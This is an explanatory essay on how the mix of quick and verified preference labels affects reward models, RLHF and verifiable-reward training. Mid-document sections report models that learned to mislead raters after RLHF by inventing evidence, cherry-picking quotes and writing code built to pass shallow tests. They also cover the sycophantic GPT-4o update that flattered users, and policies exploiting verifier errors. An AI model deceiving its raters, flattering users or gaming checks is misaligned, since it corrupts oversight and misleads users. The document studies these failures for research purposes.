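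The HelpSteer results suggest that a better starting model can improve a reward model more than extra labels. Training on HelpSteer2's five ratings gave an average of 88.8% on RewardBench with Llama 3 70B and 92.4% with the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0% as a judge before this training. On RM-Bench, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 with the HelpSteer2 data scored 70.7%, and one built on Llama 3.3 with the HelpSteer2 comparisons scored 77.3%. The training methods differed, so the newer model doesn't account for all of that 6.6-point gain. Replacing the HelpSteer2 comparisons with more than four times as many from HelpSteer3 added only 1.2 points.

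Some of the advantage of starting from an Instruct model, such as Llama2-7B-chat, comes from the human preference labels its makers had already trained it on. A developer who starts from one also inherits any mistakes in those labels.

### When volume still matters

More labels help most when they add variety. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts. In their formula, a small p means that what the policy learns from one prompt is rarely useful for another. If p is 100 times smaller, reaching the same ceiling takes 100 times as many labels.

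Careful labeling can narrow a dataset's coverage. The HelpSteer2 researchers removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them. HelpSteer3 uses specialists to cover both, but it still has gaps. The chatbot trained with its English reward model beat GPT-4o overall on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, but trailed it by almost five points on data analysis. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset contains few such tasks.

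Covering rare cases also takes many labels. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction. A random sample of 10,000 unverified labels will contain about ten such prompts. If a verified label costs ten times as much, the same money buys 1,000 verified labels, which have a 37% chance of containing none. But a reward model will learn little from ten labels if a quarter of them are wrong, and raters without medical knowledge may make even more mistakes. A developer who can recognise such prompts in advance would do better to collect them deliberately and have a pharmacist check the answers.

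## What happens when raters err in the same direction?

When raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it, and more labels only increase the model's confidence in the wrong preference. More labels do make up for random errors, which slow the model's learning.

### Adding votes for a persuasive wrong answer

Suppose 10% of pairs contain a persuasive wrong answer, like the Webb answer in the telescope example, which wins 65% of quick ratings. On the other 90% of pairs, quick raters make random mistakes 15% of the time. The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%.

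A developer who knows only the overall error rate would look up 20% in the break-even table and conclude that verification is worthwhile only if a verified label costs less than 2.3 times as much as a quick one. That conclusion is wrong for the persuasive pairs, whatever the labels cost. The squared rule gives an error rate of 65% the same value as one of 35%, because squaring 1 − 2e removes the minus sign. The labels carry the same amount of information at both rates, but at 65% they favour the wrong answer.

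On a persuasive pair, as in the telescope example, the fitted score gap is 0.62 in favour of the wrong answer. With ten labels, the right answer gets the majority by luck about one time in ten, but with 1,000 it practically never does. A reward model is seldom trained on that many labels for one pair, but it generalises across similar pairs, so 1,000 pairs with the same kind of confident headline have much the same effect.

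Majority voting, which removes random errors, makes this worse:

| Quick votes per pair | Errors on persuasive pairs | Errors on other pairs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| 9 | 83% | 0.6% | 9% |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, so a developer who watches only the last column would think that voting works.

Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either if the test labels come from the same quick raters. A reward model that has learned the raters' majority view everywhere, and so is wrong on all the persuasive pairs, agrees with 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 65% = 83% of the test labels. A model that is right on every pair agrees with only 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, so a developer comparing the two on held-out accuracy would pick the flawed one.

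Policy optimisation then turns a moderate preference into a strong habit. If the policy fully optimises the score minus a penalty of strength λ for drifting from its starting point, its odds of writing one answer instead of another are:

new odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / λ)

Suppose the starting model writes the persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 90% of the time. With the reward gap of 0.62, the wrong answer's share rises to 17% when the penalty weight λ is 1, 57% when it is 0.25, and 98% when it is 0.1. About a third of quick raters were not persuaded by the wrong answer, but with a weak penalty nearly every user would receive it.

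### Wrong answers that win more approval after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other to write programs. For 250 questions per task, people then judged whether outputs from before and after RLHF were correct, without knowing which version had written them.

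The 35 raters on the question task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. On the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question task. One learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The other, which they call task-specific, learned from people's judgements of arguments about this kind of passage. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

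| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error rate before RLHF | Rater error rate after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

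Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. On programs, under the squared rule, it would take about 7 rater verdicts before RLHF and about 135 after it to match one error-free verdict, even if all the errors were random. A developer who collected new labels on the trained model's outputs would therefore get much less information for the same money or, with the task-specific reward model, would buy labels that are mostly wrong.

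Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the question task before and after the model was trained. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Training made errors in the models' outputs harder for raters to spot. On the question task, the trained model made up evidence that sounded authoritative, or picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. The fragments fooled even raters who looked for them in the passage. The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which raters noticed at once, while the trained model kept its argument consistent. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters found them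 hard to read and relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed a rater's first test.

The programming raters ran the code, so their verdicts count as verified, but their checks were too shallow to catch the errors. The trained model had learned to pass the kind of simple tests the raters wrote.

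### Plenty of time but no passage

The judgements behind the task-specific reward model came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which studied how well people can judge an expert who has read something they have not. The raters had no time limit. They saw the question, the two possible answers and a transcript of language models arguing about them, but not the story itself.

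The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if its words matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only marked quotations. This protects against invented quotations, but it can't show that a quotation is out of context or that the next paragraph contradicts it. Even with unlimited time, the judges could not check the answers' claims against the story, so their labels are unverified by the definition used here. A reward model trained on these labels led to a higher error rate among test raters (58.5%) than one trained on general chatbot votes (48.2%).

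Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% when a single model argued for one answer, and 88% when two models argued for opposite answers. When a language model was the judge, its accuracy fell as a single model arguing for one answer became more persuasive, but rose as both debaters did. A developer who uses AI to gather evidence for raters should therefore give them the best case for each answer.

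In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code for Wen and colleagues' experiment. They argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward. When they fixed the bugs and repeated one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

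The size of the increases in the table is in doubt until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code. The error rates from before RLHF probably don't depend on those bugs, and they were already high. Raters who had the passage were wrong more than 40% of the time, and raters who could run the code were wrong 31% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for true correctness, which is what perfectly verified labels would provide. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters approved far fewer additional wrong outputs than with the other rewards. On the question task, the model learned to choose the right option but not to argue for it, and raters often marked themselves unsure. A developer who wants correct, well-explained answers would have to reward the explanations too.

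### Errors that repeat across prompts

Shared errors are most extreme when a program checks the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier replaces the reward model, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final number with an answer key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a paper on test suites for code, points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt.

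A random error would not recur on the next try. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, therefore concludes that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that errors mainly slow learning down. According to a later review of the evidence, error rates of up to 20% left their models within one point of training with a clean verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain when to expect this. Their measure of a verifier's quality is:

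J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. When both kinds of error have the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, which is also the factor that measures signal strength in preference labels.

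A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on the persuasive pairs. With a 20% overall error rate, J is 0.6, which looks safe, but on the persuasive pairs alone it is 1 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.3, so training favors the wrong answers there. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave verifiers hand-designed patterns of error on a fairly simple task and found that learning slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier result, in which models improved despite 40% randomly flipped rewards, because real verifiers usually follow fixed rules and so their errors are not random.

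Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the studies disagree because they differ in how many prompts share the same error. They tested this on a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A model with 101,706 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the correct product plus one designated wrong number for each problem. They varied whether each problem had its own wrong number or many problems shared one, and kept the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted constant.

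When the verifier accepted each wrong number on only one problem, the model's final accuracy was 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong number on all 64 problems, final accuracy averaged 84.0%. Both are far above the starting accuracy of 44.1%. The ten runs behind the 84.0% average varied widely, with wrong answers making up between 2% and 56% of accepted answers at the end. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong number became much more common in all ten runs.

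The cause is that one set of parameters handles every problem. If the model gives the wrong number where the verifier accepts it, training makes that number more likely on other problems too. Where the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely everywhere. In simplified form:

push on the wrong answer ∝ u − V

Here u is the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts that wrong answer, and V is the share of all the model's answers that it accepts. If V is 50%, a wrong answer accepted on 70% of prompts spreads, and one accepted on 30% dies out. As the model improves and V reaches 90%, the answer accepted on 70% of prompts starts to decline too. The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to give the wrong answer on every prompt, and Li and colleagues found other influences about as large, so at best it shows whether a wrong answer will become more or less common. To confirm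 that sharing one model across problems was the cause, they gave each problem its own copy. Accuracy with the universal wrong number was then 95.9%.

Preference labels probably work in a similar way. If raters get one obscure date wrong, the rest of the data doesn't train the reward model to favour that mistake elsewhere. But if they overrate answers with a confident tone on every topic, the labels from each topic train the model to reward that tone.

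Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both a universal wrong answer and isolated ones. Each repair removed the same number of errors, so counting errors would not distinguish them. Accuracy was 98.7% with the universal wrong answer removed and 90.9% with the isolated ones removed. At the higher learning rate the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's scores stayed above 97% with either repair, so the difference would not have been visible during training.

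This is a toy setting. The researchers planted the wrong answers, and a shared error was the same wrong number repeated, whereas human raters share habits such as trusting citations. Nobody has yet measured this effect with a reward model trained on human labels.

### Thumbs ratings and a flattering chatbot

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because its answers were sycophantic, meaning that they pleased users at the expense of honesty. They flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

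In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how an update had made its model sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

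A thumbs-up takes almost no effort to give, and ChatGPT's users can supply enormous numbers of them. That volume did not correct the bias, because users who enjoy agreement all err in the same direction. OpenAI's tests had the same weakness as the held-out labels in the example above. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

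OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown. Paid raters show a similar bias, though. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data.

### Raters who work under the same conditions

Raters can also share an error because of how they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material or poor working conditions may shift what raters prefer, such as toward answers that offer immediate comfort. They have not measured this and present it as a hypothesis to test. Their calculation is useful for any bias that affects some raters some of the time.

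Suppose a share f of labels is given under such conditions, which change the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The average preference then moves by f × δ, however many labels the developer collects. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. The fitted score gap is only 0.12, but at a penalty strength of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

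Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests, even without any overall bias. If raters work in groups of n and labels within a group have a correlation of ρ, the dataset is worth as many independent labels as:

number of labels / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If labels come in groups of 200 and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who treats all 1,000 as independent would expect a measured preference share to be off by about 1.6 percentage points, but the typical error would be about 7. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so 0.1 is an illustration. Collecting labels for the same pairs across vendors, regions and weeks would help a developer estimate it.

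### Experiments in which the type of error hardly mattered

Gao and colleagues tried three patterns of label noise, and all three did about the same harm. None of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when raters err in the same direction.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, appear to have tested shared errors and found them harmless. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 comparisons, in which raters say how much better one answer is on a scale from −3 to +3. They moved varying shares of the ratings by one step, which they call systematic shift noise. With every rating shifted, the reward model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, against 84.3% with the original ratings. Scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% across all the shares they tried. Replacing half of the ratings with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%.

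However, each shift went up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no common direction. A one-step shift also can't reverse a preference, because it turns a slight preference into either a tie or a clearer preference for the same answer. To imitate shared errors, the researchers could have moved every rating one step toward the longer answer. Slight preferences for the shorter answer would then become ties, and ties would become slight preferences for the longer one.

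A better reason for optimism is that some rating errors barely affect the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, a wrong score has almost no effect if the policy rarely writes the answer. In the example above, a persuasive wrong answer that starts at 0.1% instead of 10% would reach only 1.2% at λ = 0.25. The longer training runs, the rarer the answer has to be at the start for this to hold. Wrong scores that are still below the policy's average usually do no harm either, because training still makes those answers less likely.

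Some errors help, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers that it writes often, and scoring those too low can push it toward the best ones. Shang and colleagues developed measures of reward model accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it is likely to do. These measures usually predicted the trained chatbot's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly. The dangerous shared errors are those that overrate answers the model already writes often, and a developer can identify those answers by sampling the model's current outputs.

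### What verification can't correct

Verification corrects labels that are wrong because the rater missed a false claim. If both answers are accurate, a rater who has checked every claim still has to choose between them, and may prefer the longer or more flattering one for the same reasons as a quick rater. Suppose facts decide 30% of the pairs in a dataset. Verifying every pair would not reduce any bias toward length in the other 70%. Rating length separately, as HelpSteer2's annotators did, helps more with that bias.

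Flattery is harder to separate out. If a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, one answer might call the plan brilliant while another lists its weaknesses, and the developer can't look up which is right. The developer needs either instructions that describe a good answer to such a question or raters who know the field and have no stake in the plan.

Checking may also introduce a shared error by favouring answers whose claims are easy to check. If each claim had a one-in-three chance of ending without a verdict, as Niwa and colleagues' figures suggest, an answer with three claims would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the rater can't settle. A rater who marks such answers down will reward facts that are easy to look up, and a policy trained on those labels will learn to avoid true claims that take specialist knowledge or a paid archive to confirm. Discarding the undecided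 pairs removes the penalty but leaves the reward model with no examples of such claims.

A developer can look for this problem by having specialists check a sample of the answers that raters marked down for unsettled claims. If many of those claims turn out to be true, the raters need better sources or an instruction not to count unsettled claims as false. Varying the checks also helps. Wen and colleagues' trained model got wrong programs past its raters because the raters used simple, predictable tests. A few harder tests that change with each round of labeling would be more difficult for a model to learn.

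## How should a fixed budget be split between the two kinds of label?

In experiments that vary the split, the best choice changes with the budget, and mixtures do best over part of the range. The squared rule does not predict either result, because it gives each quick label a fixed value in error-free labels at any budget. Under that rule, a developer would spend everything on whichever kind provides more information per dollar, and a mixture would never do better.

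### Ten weak labels for the price of one good one

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the split directly. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. Good labels came from the datasets' answer keys and cost $1 each. Weak labels came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and cost $0.10 each. These prices are notional, and the labels Mallen and Belrose have in mind would cost far more.

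Mallen and Belrose trained the model in two stages, first on weak labels and then on good labels for different items. Each stage ended when performance on held-out labels of the same kind stopped improving. The held-out labels counted towards the budget. For each budget, they tried several splits and recorded the best. The table shows averages over three datasets, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | What that share buys | Accuracy |
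|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 1.0 | 170 weak | 60% |
| $65 | 1.0 | 650 weak | 70% |
| $257 | 0.9 | about 1,220 weak, 135 good | 77% |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | about 420 weak, 980 good | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 good | 87% |

The shares are fractions of the number of labels, not of the budget. With a $257 budget, nine in ten labels are weak, but they account for just under half of the spending. With a $1,025 budget, weak labels account for 4% of the spending.

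Mallen and Belrose ran a similar experiment on five datasets and describe three regimes. It is best to buy only weak labels up to $64, a mixture from $256 to just under $1,024, and only good labels from about $1,024. In the table, weak labels still get 4% of the money at $1,025, but this hardly contradicts the rule.

### Why the best split changes

With $64, a developer can buy 64 good labels, which is too few to train on. The same money buys 640 weak labels, and since most of them are right, they improve the model. After about a thousand weak labels, the model has learned most of what it can from them, so the next dollar is better spent on good labels, which can correct the small model's mistakes. Once the developer can afford enough good labels to train the model almost fully, weak labels add little.

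Weak labels quickly lose their advantage as their price rises. With a budget of $257, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% when the price of a weak label rose from $0.10 to $0.50. With $1,025 it fell from 82% to 80%, and with $4,097 it was 87% at both prices.

This wouldn't happen if the weak labels' errors were random. At a cost ratio of 10, weak labels would then be the better buy at every budget unless more than 34% of them were wrong. The actual results probably differ because one small model wrote all the weak labels. It fails on the same kinds of question each time, and the larger model learns to copy those failures.

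A simplified calculation shows how shared errors produce a mixture. Suppose a developer uses labels to estimate a single number, such as how much a correct citation should add to an answer's score. All the weak labels share an error of typical size b, in an unknown direction, where b is a fraction of the random spread of one label. Apart from that error, a weak label is as informative as a good one. Then n weak labels are worth this many good ones:

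n / (1 + b²n)

Without a shared error, b is zero and n weak labels are worth n good ones. With one, their combined value can never exceed 1/b², however many the developer buys. If r is the cost ratio, another dollar of weak labels is the better purchase only until the developer has:

n = (√r − 1) / b²

With r = 10 and b = 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), the developer should first buy up to 865 weak labels, for about $86, and spend the rest of the budget on good ones. Weak labels would then take all of a $65 budget, 34% of $257, 8% of $1,025 and 2% of $4,097. In the experiment, the best shares for weak labels were 100%, 47%, 4% and zero, a similar pattern.

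In this calculation, the right number of quick labels depends on their price and their shared error but not on the total budget, so any extra money goes to verified labels.

### Larger models and better weak labels

Mallen and Belrose tested whether the regimes depend on model size, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably elicited Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget.

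Under the squared rule, about six of these weak labels should be as useful as one good label, and a dollar buys ten weak labels. Good labels still gave better results, which is further evidence that the errors were not random. However, the GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively, and OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations.

Mallen and Belrose tentatively conclude that the mixed regime also exists for larger models, but at smaller budgets. This is because a large model already knows many of the answers in these tasks, so a few good labels are enough to show it what the developer wants. For a reward model that judges facts, a stronger starting model is therefore a reason to start verifying labels at a smaller budget. The reason is weaker when the labels reflect a particular group's tastes, which the model cannot know in advance.

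Better weak labels had the opposite effect. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of a 0.5-billion-parameter one, weak labels alone did better and the mixture's advantage shrank. For a developer, the equivalent would be quick raters who share few mistakes.

### Spending the good labels where the model is unsure

Mallen and Belrose also tried uncertainty sampling. After the weak stage, they bought good labels for the items where the model's predicted probability was closest to 50%, instead of for a random selection.

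At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a small gain given that results varied by one to two points between runs. At $1,025, both methods reached 82%, but the best mixture with uncertainty sampling used about 540 good labels instead of 980 and spent the difference on weak ones. That helps if expert hours are scarce, though it doesn't save money. At $65 and below there were no good labels to place, and at $4,097 the method made no difference.

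It also slows training, because the experts can't start until the weak stage has finished. And it can miss the most harmful errors, because a model that has learned a shared mistake from the weak labels may have high confidence in its answer, so the item never reaches an expert.

At a small budget of $65, putting two weakly labeled examples into the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Quadrupling the budget without these examples raised it from 70% to 77%. Accuracy depended on the quality of the training labels but hardly at all on the quality of the examples in the prompt.

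### How far the dollar figures carry over

Each item in these experiments had one right answer, and the model learned to classify items rather than compare answers. Nobody optimised another model against the trained one. Policy optimisation amplifies shared errors, so a developer who plans to use the reward model for it should probably switch to verified labels sooner than they would if only accuracy mattered.

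Human raters differ from one another more than copies of one model do, so more of their errors should be random, and quick human labels may stay useful for longer as more are added. The price of the weak labels is also an assumption. The small model was first trained on 8,000 correctly labeled items, which at $1 each would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The experiment therefore applies to a developer who already has a cheap source of labels.

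The thresholds of $64 and $1,024 depend on how many labels the task needs. Reward models usually train on tens of thousands of labels or more, so their thresholds are probably much higher. A developer can find them by buying quick labels in batches, doubling the total each time, and testing the reward model on a verified set. When doubling the total no longer raises accuracy on that set, further spending should go to verified labels.

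### A formula for true outcomes and comparisons

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive the best split for a related problem, estimating a statistical quantity rather than training a reward model. One of their examples is how strongly hedging words such as "maybe" are related to the politeness of online requests.

For every request, two AI models guess a politeness score, and the guesses are treated as free. For a price of 1, the researcher can buy a comparison, which reveals which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price ρ, the researcher can buy the true score, which also settles the comparison. With a budget B, the constraint is:

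ρ × (number of true scores) + (number of comparisons) ≤ B

Their method picks the split that makes the final estimate vary least. Let α₁ be the share of items with a true score and α₂ the share with only a comparison. In the version that treats all items alike, the variance is proportional to the following, after some rearranging:

(e₁ − e₂) / α₁ + (e₂ − e₃) / (α₁ + α₂) + e₃

Here e₁ is all the variation in the items that affects the estimate, e₂ is the part that the free guesses and a comparison together account for, and e₃ is the part that the guesses alone account for. The first term is the variation that can be learned only from true scores, so it shrinks only as the developer buys more of them. The second is variation that can also be learned from a comparison, so buying either true scores or comparisons reduces it.

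If α₁ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. No number of comparisons can replace the true scores entirely, unless a comparison reveals everything that a true score does. Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons belong in the best mixture whenever:

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

The right-hand side is how much more a true score reveals than a comparison does. This resembles the break-even cost ratio, except that passing the threshold means adding comparisons to the true scores, not replacing them. Minimising the variance under the budget also gives the proportions, as long as there are plenty of unlabeled items:

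(α₁ + α₂) / α₁ = √((ρ − 1)(e₂ − e₃) / (e₁ − e₂))

Suppose the free guesses account for 50% of the variation, and a comparison raises this to 60%. A true score accounts for the remaining 50 points, five times the 10 points a comparison adds, so comparisons are worth buying if a true score costs more than five times as much. The table shows what happens at two higher prices if the budget is enough for an average of one comparison per item.

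| Price of a true score | Comparisons bought per true score | Share of money spent on comparisons | Variance compared with buying only true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 2% lower |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 12.5% lower |

The comparisons help, but most of the budget still goes to true scores because, in this example, the comparisons add very little information beyond the guesses.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia that people had scored for politeness, setting the cost of a true score at 20 to 200 times that of a comparison. They used 1,000 requests with known scores to estimate the best split, then applied it to 2,000 others. Over 100 repetitions, this mix of scores and comparisons gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and the intervals contained the right value about as often as they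 should. Using the requests' features to choose which ones to score narrowed the intervals further. The final estimate did not reuse the first 1,000 scores, so the method is worthwhile only if their cost is small compared with that of the rest of the project.

The best proportions in this theory don't depend on the budget, but in Mallen and Belrose's experiments they did. One reason is that Dong and colleagues calculated each comparison from the true score, so none was wrong. The formula accounts for less informative labels but not for incorrect ones.

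### Good labels that improve the cheap ones

Good labels can also make the cheap ones more accurate. *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) split 1,000 labels into 200 from people and 800 from GPT-3.5, on four tasks in finance and medicine. People labeled the items the model in training was least certain about. GPT-3.5 labeled the rest, with the most similar human-labeled items in its prompt as examples. Half of the human labels were used in the first round and a quarter in the second, so that GPT-3.5 had good examples early.

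The resulting model beat one trained on three times as many human labels and no GPT-3.5 labels. The 800 GPT-3.5 labels therefore helped more than 400 extra human labels on these tasks, although some of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the items. The "human" labels were the datasets' own answers, so the experiment does not include human mistakes.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies the same idea to preference labels on a much larger scale. The team collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The process began with eight rounds on about a million pairs, and each round had four steps:

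1. People verified a batch of pairs, using search engines and AI tools.
2. A group of language models judged other pairs, with up to eight similar human-verified pairs in the prompt.
3. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the human-verified ones.
4. For each verified pair that the reward model got wrong, the team fetched eight similar unchecked pairs for the next round. For pairs it got right, they fetched fewer the more confident it was.

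The team filtered the remaining pairs automatically. They trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs, then kept a remaining pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the eight rounds.

### How many labels people verified, and what they added

The team says humans verified fewer than 500,000 of the final 26 million pairs, or at most 2%. The real number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

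Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Ten seconds is too short to open and read a source, so for some labels the annotator probably just confirmed a check that a language model had already made.

The team repeated the eight rounds without the human labels to see what those labels contributed. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks. The last column gives the score when pairs the process had rejected were added with their labels reversed.

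| How the team selected the training pairs | Score after eight rounds | Score with reversed pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 72.2 | – |
| Language models and a reward model, no human labels | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| The same process guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points without the reversed pairs and 8.5 points with them. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model. The human labels served as examples for the judges, as a test set and as a guide to which pairs to fetch next, and the experiment doesn't show which use mattered most.

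A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of verification. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different rules, and the team trained a reward model on each set, starting from a score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 when they also saw a language model's notes on what a good answer needed. It rose by 3.2 under the full rules, which required annotators to search the web for factual claims and use a language model to run code.

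Before any labels were checked, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unverified labels could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is too large for that, but the full rules gave annotators AI help with more than facts, so fact-checking may not explain all of it. The checked labels were better, but the comparison was not at equal cost, so it doesn't show that they were a better use of the budget.

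People without AI tools agreed with the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs. If the verified labels were all correct, about 19% of the unaided labels on those pairs were wrong, and each verified label was worth about 2.6 unaided ones under the squared rule. Language models with similar verified pairs in the prompt matched the verified labels 93% of the time. That figure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the people who made the verified labels had used such models themselves.

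The Skywork team suggests prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a judge's label and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. Their example for a $50,000 budget spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 judges' labels, then adds several million filtered pairs, which would put it tens of thousands of dollars over budget. The plan would fit with 200,000 judges' labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs instead, and human labels would then take half of the money. That is close to the best split at $257 in Mallen and Belrose's table, but the Skywork example is an illustration and not a tested optimum.

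### Errors that survive, and pairs nobody could decide

People checked a sample of the pairs that the filter kept and agreed with 86% of the labels. If the other 14% are mistakes, the 26 million pairs contain about 3.6 million wrong labels. The filter kept a label only if its models agreed with it, so these errors are not random but mistakes that the models share with the original labelers. The filter still reduced errors, since agreement was just 71% when the team used older reward models to choose the pairs.

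Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide and prioritized objective ones, so the human labels that guide everything else come mostly from clear cases. The team acknowledges that its rules may not fully capture minority preferences. Most benchmarks also consist of clear cases, so high scores on them wouldn't reveal a weakness on unclear ones.

The effect of discarding these pairs might show in the "Ties" category of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Its prompts have several equally good answers, and a reward model does well if it doesn't strongly favour one of them. The team's main 8-billion-parameter model had a higher overall average than the twelve other leading reward models and AI judges in its comparison, but nine of the twelve beat it on ties. A model that never sees two equally good answers during training gets little signal that such pairs exist. The team did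 not test whether discarding the pairs caused the low score, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version did far worse on ties (34.0 against 81.2), so model size matters too.

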